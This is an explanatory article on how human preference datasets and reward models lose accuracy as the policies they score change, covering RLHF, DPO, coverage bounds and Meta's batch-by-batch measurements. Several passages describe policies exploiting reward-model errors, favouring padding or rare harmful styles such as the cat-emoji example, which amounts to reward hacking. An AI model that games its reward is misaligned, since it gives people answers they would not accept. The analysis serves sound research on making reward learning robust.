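# How human preference datasets age as language models move beyond them

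## What is a preference dataset, and in what sense can it age?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference comparisons, each containing a prompt, two answers written by language models, and a record of which answer a person preferred. Developers train language models on these comparisons to improve qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is engaging. The general technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

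Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers reuse them for later models, whose answers are less and less like the ones people compared. A preference dataset ages when it becomes a worse guide to which of a current model's answers people would prefer, even if every record in it is still accurate.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, gives two candidate answers to a prompt that asks for the capital of France. Answer A is the single word "Paris." The annotator picks answer B, which adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower.

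Real datasets usually also record how much better the chosen answer is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, dropped the pair if even those lay far apart, and otherwise averaged them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* then converts each comparison to a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It keeps only the sign of the average, so "slightly better" and "much better" are recorded the same way.

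To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 and B scores 3, the gap is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so people should choose B roughly 88 times in 100. Scores of 101 and 103 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

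Nobody can observe r, so developers estimate it with a reward model, typically a copy of a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Training lowers this loss:

L(r) = −average over D of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here D is the dataset, x a prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In the Paris comparison, a score of 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the rejected one gives a loss of about 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

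The reward model then stands in for the annotator. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, written π, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every answer y it might give to prompt x. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability toward answers with high scores. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

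where the average runs over prompts and over answers the policy itself writes. The policy as it stood before this stage is π₀, the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it: it is the average, over answers from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The number β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become eight times likelier than it was under π₀ pays a penalty of 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21 points of reward.

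That penalty is relevant to aging because it was meant partly to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, gives this as one of several reasons for including it. So the designers of RLHF already expected a reward model to be trustworthy only near the answers it had learned from.

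Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They started from a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

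The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

L(π) = −average over D of log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of answer B and halves that of answer A, with β again at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. A tie has no effect because NVIDIA's code enters the first answer as both chosen and rejected, and the two terms cancel.

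Old data can cause problems at different points in these two procedures. When a developer trains against a reward model, the policy writes new answers, and a model fitted to old answers scores them. DPO uses no new answers and instead changes the probabilities of the stored ones, including answers that the policy would hardly ever write. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated this problem because they expected people to reuse public datasets generated by other models. In that case, they advised first fine-tuning the policy on the preferred answers and using the result as π₀, which narrows the mismatch.

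### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data consists of comparisons between answers written by the model in training, or by a very recent version of it. Comparisons between answers from any other model, including older versions of the same one, are off-policy. In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy only if the samples used for an update come from the exact current version of the model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a training stage in which the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts and a single update used all 2,048.

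People who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, they mean that the answers come from the current family of models. Lambert considers such data important for good results but admits that the need for it is poorly documented. Much of the support is indirect, from reports in which developers of models such as Llama 2 describe several rounds of RLHF. Because of this loose usage, a comparison between month-old checkpoints of the same model may count as on-policy in one paper's experiments and off-policy in another's.

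The judgments can also be old even when the answers are new. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model compares every pair. The developers trained that reward model with the HelpSteer3 method, and HelpSteer3's human annotators compared answers from 17 models popular in August 2024, such as Gemma 2 and Mistral Large 2.

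### Three kinds of aging

The record that an annotator chose B over A will always be true, but it may not help to rank a later model's answers. Suppose a later model writes two new answers to the question about France. Answer C gives the date and adds that the royal court spent most of the century before the Revolution at Versailles. Answer D gives the date and adds three paragraphs on hotel prices. The loss on the old record depends only on r(A) and r(B), so it stays at 0.13 whatever scores C and D receive. A reward model that has learned to favor length fits the record as well as one that has learned to favor relevant history, but the two models rank C and D in opposite orders.

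This is a loss of coverage, because later answers fall outside the range of the old ones. HelpSteer3's guidelines, for example, required annotators to skip any task that needed internet access, files on a computer, images, or knowledge of events after July 2024, and any prompt calling for more than 2,000 words. That was sensible, since the models that wrote the answers might have lacked those abilities. But language models now routinely search the web and run code, and the dataset contains no human judgments of answers that depend on either.

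Ziegler and colleagues described this shift in 2019 and tested a remedy: they kept collecting comparisons on the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, human judges preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model had seen only the original model's answers. When the task was to continue a passage in a cheerful or a descriptive style, the extra collection made almost no difference, and the judges split 50 to 50 and 52 to 48. The researchers thought this might be because the style tasks need very little data. The experiments used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, but they suggest that the harm from the shift depends on the task.

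Later answers can also be better than the old preferred ones while covering the same material. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the one shown beside it, and both may be wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, two widely used datasets from 2022 and 2023, contain answers from models that were weak by the standards of May 2025. Prompts age too. Many of HelpSteer3's multilingual prompts come from ChatGPT users before April 2023, and people judged the paired answers to these prompts to be closer in quality than those in the rest of the dataset. One explanation Wang and colleagues offer is that users kept their requests simple because they expected little from the models of the time.

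How much a preference dataset's age matters depends on how the dataset is used. A comparison between two poor answers can still correctly show that clear writing is better than muddled writing, and Lambert notes that models do learn from such pairs. The risk is clearer with DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one even when the model being trained would already have written something better than both.

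Finally, people can change what they ask for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's ChatGPT forerunner *InstructGPT*, reports that the labeling instructions changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same helpful answer containing a false claim could win under the earlier instructions and lose under the later ones. Lambert makes the broader point in his lecture that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on how the choice is framed, which is awkward for a field that collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. He cites psychology and economics for this in the slides, but gives no estimate of how many stored labels would flip.

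Standards can also differ between groups of annotators working at the same time. Wang and colleagues found that one vendor's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while another vendor's, who handled the multilingual pairs, hedged more. The researchers suggest the vendors' training and the easier prompts as possible causes.

A developer can show the old pairs to new annotators to find out whether standards have changed, and can replace the old labels with the new ones. But relabeling old pairs doesn't improve the dataset's coverage, because C and D remain unranked until someone compares answers like them.

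### Why developers keep old comparisons

Price is one obstacle to replacing old comparisons with new ones for every model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026), Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgment by a leading AI model costs less than one cent. At $1 to $10 per comparison, collecting a dataset the size of HelpSteer3 would cost roughly $40,000 to $400,000, and having three to five specialists judge every pair would cost more. The same number of model-generated labels would cost under $405.

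Buying preference data is also slow. Lambert's chapter describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000 that delivers data over six weeks. Buyers have to reserve mathematics or coding annotators weeks in advance, and they should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones while they refine the instructions. If a team is not ready to train on the data when it arrives, the data may be stale by the time the team uses it.

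Researchers who study aging also need someone to judge the new answers as well as the old, and many of them simulate the human judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the truth by definition. This stand-in, called a gold reward model, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then check any new answer against the gold model at almost no cost. However, this setup leaves out changes in human standards, since the gold model's preferences stay fixed, and the inconsistency of human judgments.

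Little human preference data is public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their collection methods, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication. Another source is the arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 such comparisons covering 53 models. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that an arena run by the French government collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. The paper also notes that arenas typically publish only some of the data they collect.

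Developers and researchers therefore reuse a few datasets heavily. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model on HelpSteer3, the part of Arena 140K that permits commercial use, and some synthetic safety data, then used the same mixture for the RLHF stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 in March 2026. By October it was also using newly collected preference data, which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes as part of a training mixture similar to that of an earlier model. Academic work often relies on even older data. *PerSPL* (2026), an October paper on fitting models to individual users' tastes, uses four datasets released between 2020 and 2024, the oldest of which consists of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

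## Why does a reward model fail on answers unlike those it learned from?

A reward model is trained on one set of answers and then used to score another. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the rule connecting an input to its correct label stays the same. Here the inputs are pairs of answers and the rule is human judgment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences among answers like those in its training data and how well it does so among answers from the optimized policy.

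Covariate shift does not always cause errors, just as someone who learned addition on two-digit numbers can also add five-digit ones. Reward models fail under covariate shift for two reasons. Some cannot represent the rule people follow, so they learn an approximation that works only on the old answers. Others could represent the rule, but the old answers don't contain enough information to identify it. More comparisons of the old kind sometimes fix the second problem, but never the first.

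### A reward model that uses only length

Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of a developer's old comparisons. In 60 of every 100 pairs, the longer answer contains facts that the shorter one lacks, and it wins 54 of those pairs. In the other 40, both answers contain the same facts, and the longer one wins only 16 because people find the extra words tiresome.

The developer fits a reward model whose only input is which answer is longer. It learns one number, w, the amount by which the longer answer's score exceeds the shorter one's. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that the longer answer is preferred matches the observed frequency, so σ(w) = 0.7 and w is about 0.85. Using a billion comparisons instead of a few thousand would only estimate the same value more precisely.

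A better policy now puts the facts into every answer, so only the second kind of pair remains, and the longer answer wins 40% of the time. The reward model still scores the longer answer higher, so its accuracy drops from 70% to 40%. Its average loss on the new pairs is about 0.87, worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring every answer the same. The best length-only model for the new pairs has a w of about −0.41 and a loss of 0.67.

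People in this example always wanted facts and disliked padding. Longer answers used to contain more facts, but they no longer do. If a model's only input is length, this change is indistinguishable from a reversal in human taste.

Next, the developer adds a second input that records whether an answer contains the facts, and refits the model to the same old comparisons. The model learns to add about 2.60 points for the facts and subtract 0.41 for being longer. These scores reproduce both win rates in the old data, where the longer answer wins 90% of the time when only it has the facts and 40% when both do. Accuracy on the old pairs rises to 78%. On the new pairs, people split 60 to 40, so no model can be right more than 60% of the time. The refitted model reaches that limit by preferring the shorter answer, so the old dataset has aged badly only for the model without the second input.

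*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the general case by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, such as length. If the two parts are related differently in deployment than in the preference data, training can shift probability toward answers that score well on the spurious part but that people would not accept. In an example from the paper, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

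### Why unlimited old data can leave the error in place

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the general argument. It starts with a reference policy π₀ that generates pairs of answers for people to compare. L_old(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model r over pairs from π₀, and L_new(r) is its average loss over pairs from the policy at a later point in training.

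As the number of old comparisons grows, the fitted reward model approaches r_old, the one with the lowest L_old among all those the network can represent. To improve the later policy, though, the developer needs the one with the lowest L_new, which can be called r_new. By definition, nothing in the class beats r_new on the new pairs:

L_new(r_old) ≥ L_new(r_new)

The two sides are guaranteed to match only while the policy is still π₀, which is usually the case only for the first update. After that, r_old is generally the wrong target, and more old comparisons only bring the reward model closer to it. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data. In the length example, w is 0.85 in r_old and −0.41 in r_new.

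The error then passes to the policy. Each update follows a gradient computed from the reward model's scores, so the gradient is generally inconsistent too. The policy that maximizes r_old can score no higher under r_new than the policy that maximizes r_new, and it will usually score lower. Even unlimited training doesn't correct this, because it optimizes the policy for r_old.

This argument assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state, that the true human reward function generally lies outside the class of functions the reward model can represent. Statisticians call this misspecification. If the true function were in the class, it would minimize the loss on both the old pairs and the new ones, and r_old and r_new would not conflict. In the length example, adding the facts as an input brought the true function into the class and removed the conflict.

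The argument also doesn't determine how large the error is. If the network comes very close to human judgment, r_old and r_new may be almost the same. The researchers illustrate the problem with a big mismatch, in which the true reward is a surface with many ripples and the reward model is a tiny network with four hidden units. The reward model is accurate around the starting policy but becomes inaccurate as the policy moves, so the true reward rises and then falls. They propose repairing such a model by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy would be likely to produce.

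### When the old answers leave the question open

Suppose the reward model again has both inputs, but in every old pair the longer answer was also the only one with the facts, and it won 70% of the time. To match that rate, the points for facts and the points for length must add up to about 0.85. The model could give all 0.85 to the facts, all of it to length, or 1.25 to the facts and −0.41 to length. These three versions fit the old data equally well. On new pairs, where both answers have the facts, the first version scores the two answers equally, the second scores the longer one higher, and the third scores the shorter one higher.

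The model could represent the right rule here, but the old answers are also consistent with other rules, and a billion more pairs of the same kind would not change that. A modest number of pairs in which both answers contain the facts would be enough to identify the right one, and the developer could keep using all the old comparisons alongside them.

Between these extremes, informative pairs exist but are rare. If both answers contain the facts in 1% of 1,000 old pairs, the developer has ten relevant comparisons. People prefer the longer answer 40% of the time, but there is about a one in six chance that they prefer it in at least six of the ten, and the model would then learn to reward padding. More old data fixes this shortage. With 100,000 old comparisons, about 1,000 would be relevant, and the same mistake would be extremely unlikely.

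Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much data it takes. Maximum likelihood is the ordinary way of fitting a model, and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is an instance of it. They proved that if the model class contains the true rule, then, under some technical conditions, the extra loss on new inputs shrinks in proportion to

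Tr(I_new · I_old⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of old examples. I_old and I_new are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information an old or a new example gives about the model's parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product. In the length example, this trace is 1 divided by the share of old pairs in which both answers contain the facts. It is 2.5 when the share is 40%, 100 when it is 1%, and infinite when there are no such pairs. A dataset with a 1% share therefore needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons as a fresh dataset to do equally well on the new answers.

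Ge and colleagues also proved that when a reward model can represent human judgment, no other method can beat ordinary fitting on the same old data by more than a constant factor. Corrections can therefore improve the result by at most that factor. If the model can't represent human judgment, ordinary fitting loses this guarantee.

### Can any reward model represent human judgment?

Ge and colleagues think misspecification matters less and less, since large models are flexible enough to come close to almost any rule. That seems plausible for the length example, because a reward model built on a language model reads the whole answer and could learn to check for facts.

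But there is a limit that a bigger network can't remove, because a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three people with perfectly consistent tastes whose combined preferences go in a circle. To make their example concrete, suppose the three people rank a short answer, a detailed one and a funny one:

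| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funny | Short | Detailed |
| 2 | Detailed | Funny | Short |
| 3 | Short | Detailed | Funny |

Two of the three people prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to funny, and two prefer funny to short. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because the short answer would have to score higher than the detailed one, the detailed one higher than the funny one, and the funny one higher than the short one.

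Munos and colleagues proved that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best reward model depends on which policy wrote the answers. The best-fitting scores match each answer's average win rate against the policy's other answers, so a different mix of answers leads to different scores. Suppose two thirds of people prefer short answers to detailed ones, two thirds prefer detailed to funny, and two thirds prefer funny to short. If a policy writes all three kinds equally often, each wins half the time on average and all get the same score. If nearly all of its answers are funny, the detailed answer scores higher than the short one, because it wins two thirds of its comparisons with funny answers and the short one wins only a third. The reward model would then predict that people choose detailed over short 80% of the time, but only a third of people do.

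Munos and colleagues suggest using a pairwise preference model instead, which reads two answers together and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The ideal prediction for any pair is the share of people who prefer the first answer. This share doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data, so the ideal pairwise model is the same whoever wrote the answers, as long as the data includes them. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers would have to relearn a reward model completely for each round of training, but could keep a pairwise model and add new comparisons to it, which would help anyone who has kept a dataset.

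However, the paper limits the claim to perfect models. It says that with an approximate model or finite data, the predictions can still depend on who wrote the answers, because accuracy depends on how many comparisons the model has seen near a given pair. Reading two answers together also doesn't supply a missing feature. A pairwise model given only which answer was longer would learn "70%" from the old pairs and be just as wrong about the new ones. The paper says its experiments, on summarizing text, were not intended to show that either approach is superior.

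### Coverage, and why DPO needs more of it

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give coverage a formal definition, which they take from reinforcement learning. If μ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset, then μ covers a policy π with constant C when

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and answer y

If the new policy writes an answer 30% of the time and the old policy wrote it 1% of the time, C must be at least 30. If the old policy never wrote it, no finite C is large enough. Global coverage means that a single finite C is large enough for every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy π₀.

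Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, while online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can work with local coverage. "Online" here refers to ordinary RLHF, even if the reward model is trained entirely on old comparisons.

Suppose π₀ gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each and never writes a third, terrible answer, so the dataset contains only the first two. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as π₀, because it changes the probabilities of the first two by the same factor and nothing in the training data penalizes the third. The loss is also the same for probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

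In online training, the policy would soon write the third answer, and the KL penalty would apply at once. The reward model might still overrate that answer, so Song and colleagues also assume that its scores stay between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The KL divergence then can't exceed 2R/β, and the dataset only has to cover policies within that distance. Without a limit on the scores, online training would also fail on the same counterexample.

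For both DPO and online training, the gap between the trained policy and the best one is guaranteed to be at most proportional to C · √ε, where ε is the reward's average squared error on answers from π₀. C is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for online training, which is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

The local constant, though smaller, can still be large. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. In the three-answer case, if π₀ gives the terrible answer a one in a billion chance, a policy that writes it 90% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 18. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can stay within a KL limit and still make some answers exponentially more likely, so they have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

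The theorems assume that π₀ wrote the answers in the dataset. When a developer reuses comparisons from 2024 to train a 2026 model, π₀ is the 2026 model before RLHF, which did not write those answers and may already produce very different ones. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to π₀, but this helps little if the reward model is unreliable on π₀'s answers.

To test their explanation, Song and colleagues kept DPO's stored comparisons but added a KL penalty computed on new, unlabeled answers from the policy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for ordinary DPO. The KL divergence fell from about 69 to 49. These are small models from 2024, but one would expect this improvement if DPO were harmed by not accounting for unseen answers.

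Missing answers don't always cause failure. Song and colleagues also describe a case with three answers in which the features of the middle one are the average of the other two. If people prefer the middle answer to one of the outer ones, a simple linear policy can learn to favor the other outer answer even more, although it never appeared in the data. This works if human preferences continue in the same direction, but they may not, since people can prefer two examples to one without wanting ten.

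Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that full coverage isn't enough for DPO either, because DPO can also be misspecified. Its reward is a function of the policy's probabilities, so it can learn only rewards that some setting of the policy's parameters can express. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO learns the closest fit, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

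Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a starting policy that writes each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Most of the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises its probability, which lowers that of the second, the best answer. The average true reward falls, even though the data is unlimited and clean and the reference policy covers every answer.

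The result doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' positive theorem, which assumes that DPO's implied reward is accurate on the old answers. A policy that can't express the true reward may never reach that accuracy. Gopalan and colleagues also question Song and colleagues' negative result, saying it is unclear whether DPO would arrive at the bad policy in the proof. The one-parameter example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common, since real language models have billions of parameters.

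### How a small average error produces a bad policy

Even a reward model with very low error on its training distribution can lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) explain why in a post summarizing their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

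The first result is that a training distribution that gives every answer some probability, however small, is safe for a small enough ε. But the guarantee requires the average error to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer. If that probability is one in a billion, the average error has to be below a billionth of the range of possible rewards, which no developer could achieve or check.

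For any fixed limit ε on the reward model's average error, however, a training distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's answers make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could score every other answer correctly but give these the top score. Its average error would be tiny because the answers are so rare, but the policy that maximizes its scores would produce only those answers.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model learns to give low scores to harmful answers in ordinary English because the training data contains some of them, but the data contains hardly any harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If such answers make up one in 10,000, a reward model can be as wrong as possible about all of them and still have an average error of no more than 0.01% of the reward range. Collecting data on cat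 emojis wouldn't solve the problem, because there are many other odd styles. With ε at 1%, a hundred separate bad styles are enough to make every possible training distribution unsafe, since they can't all have more than 1% of the data.

A KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee. If the reference model π₀ gives a bad answer a low enough probability, a reward model can predict preferences well on typical pairs and still overrate that answer by enough to outweigh the penalty. Song and colleagues avoid this problem only by capping the scores and assuming a reasonably small coverage constant.

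These are worst-case results. One badly mistaken reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and that they don't know how much this contributes to the problems in real systems. For old datasets, the theorem mainly means that a good score on held-out comparisons from the same dataset can't guarantee that a reward model is safe to use with a new policy.

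Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, offer a bound that depends on how far the policy has actually moved. They call the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the current policy's answers reward shift. Its contribution to the error in the policy's estimated performance is at most

C · √L, where C = √(1 + χ²(D_new ‖ D_old))

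L is the reward model's mean squared error on D_old, the old distribution of prompts and answers, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The χ² divergence measures how much the current policy's distribution, D_new, differs from D_old. C is 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when the policy often produces answers that were rare in D_old.

Suppose the reward model's typical error on old answers is 0.1, so √L = 0.1. If a style of answer made up 10% of the old data and makes up 90% of the new policy's output, and nothing else has changed, C is about 2.8 and the error is at most 0.28. If the style has gone from 1% to 99%, C is about 9.9 and the bound is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new policy writes something that had zero probability under the old distribution, C is infinite.

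The true error may be far lower than the bound. Developers also can't compute the bound directly, because L compares the reward model with the true human reward, which pairwise choices don't reveal. The bound still helps separate the causes of aging. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the answers. If each factor is 3, the reward model's error could grow ninefold. Asking people to compare the current policy's new answers to old prompts would reduce the answer factor but not the prompt factor.

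The formula also suggests that a developer can pay for more comparisons like the old ones, which can reduce L, or for comparisons closer to what the current policy writes, which can reduce C. If Ackermann and colleagues are right that reward models can't fully represent human judgment, more data like the old can't reduce L below some minimum. Once L reaches that minimum, only comparisons closer to the current policy's answers can tighten the bound.

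## How much accuracy does a reward model lose as the models it scores change?

Theory does not determine the size of the loss, so it has to be measured. A direct way is to train a reward model on one batch of human comparisons and count how often it agrees with people on later batches. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind from Meta, which developed chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users of these apps can create AI characters and talk to them, and Meta wanted the conversations to be engaging. The team started from Llama 3.1, built 15 versions of its chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, and collected new human comparisons along the way.

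### Four batches of comparisons

For recorded chats, annotators read the conversation and chose the more engaging of two possible replies. For live chats, they talked to the character themselves and chose between two replies at each turn.

Each reward model started as a copy of Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on all the comparisons available up to its cutoff date in late 2024. The table shows how often each one scored the annotators' preferred reply higher in comparisons from recorded chats.

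| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The September model was 72.5% accurate on its own batch but only 57.2% accurate on the October batch, which is dated 25 days later. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

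After that first step it lost almost no more accuracy, scoring 55.8% on the November batch and 57.5% on the December one. The October model similarly fell from 72.1% to about 56% on both later batches. So elapsed time mattered much less than whether the training data included comparisons from the same batch. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captures relatively distinct preferences. A reward model may also be more accurate on its own batch because the test comparisons share characters, topics and annotators with the training comparisons. In that case, the first drop overstates the effect of aging.

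Live chats were harder. The September model agreed with annotators 60.8% of the time on its own batch, but only 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% of the time on the next three, about as often as random guessing would. Even the December model reached only 66.9% on its own batch.

Adding the October comparisons to the training data restored accuracy on October's recorded chats, raising it from 57.2% to 72.1%. Later models also remained accurate on earlier batches. The December model scored 74.2% on the September batch, slightly better than the model trained when that batch was new. For live chats, the largest drop on an old batch was from 64.4% to 62.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping their annotation guidelines largely unchanged.

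If a reward model of this size couldn't represent the annotators' preferences, it would have had to compromise to fit all four batches, and should have lost accuracy on at least some of them. Instead, one model trained on all four did about as well on each batch as the model trained when that batch was the newest. The September model therefore more likely failed because the September comparisons fitted several possible rules, which the later comparisons narrowed down. However, a model with 70 billion parameters might also recognize a reply's batch from its style and apply a different rule to each batch.

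The table can't show how much the old comparisons helped with the new ones, because every later model trained on both.

### What else changed between the batches

Nie and colleagues took some replies from a pool of models and made others by having a model rewrite a reply according to instructions. They don't report which models wrote the replies in each batch, so it isn't clear how much the mix of models changed between September and October, or whether changes in Meta's chat model caused its reward model to lose 15 points of accuracy.

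The prompts changed too. Meta's reward models read the character's description and the whole conversation before scoring a reply. Many of those conversations came from recent users, who bring new characters and topics. The conversations also include earlier replies from the chat model the user was talking to, so a new chat model changes the prompts as well as the replies being scored.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta added image generation, first at the user's request and later whenever the model predicted that a picture would enrich the conversation. The team changed the questions it asked annotators as it added such features and observed failures. For example, after finding that version 12 of the chat model overused emojis, it adjusted its annotation guidelines for later versions. Some of these changes may fall outside the four batches, but they make it hard to treat the batches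 as the same task with newer answers.

Harder comparisons are a less likely explanation. If the October batch had contained more closely matched responses or more careless labels, the December model should have done worse on it too, yet its accuracy on the four batches of recorded chats ranged only from 73.5% to 75.4%. The same check is useful whenever a reward model does badly on newer data. For example, reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the original RewardBench, but its designers set out to make it harder, so the difference doesn't measure aging.

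Label noise limits every score in the table, and it also makes drops look smaller. Suppose a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, and a reward model agrees with the correct labels a fraction a of the time. Its measured accuracy is then

0.5 + (1 − 2e) · (a − 0.5)

If one label in five is wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 70% shows up as a fall in measured accuracy from 74% to 62%, a loss of 12 points instead of 20.

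Noisy labels can hide improvement in a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations, then trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy against one randomly chosen label per pair was 59.0%, the same as without this training. On pairs with unanimous labels, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Unanimous pairs are clearer cases and don't represent the full range of comparisons, but without them the team would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing.

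To isolate the change in answers, a researcher would need to have an older and a newer model answer the same prompts, and have the same annotators judge both sets of answers during the same weeks under the same instructions. The researcher would then train one reward model on the older answers and another on the newer ones, and test both on the newer answers. Any difference in accuracy would have to come from the training answers, since the prompts, the difficulty of the comparisons and the label noise would be the same for both reward models.

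### Changing only the answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, but with correctness in place of human preference. Their judges are language models that read a question and two answers, write out their reasoning and name the better answer. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style math problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing which model wrote an answer.

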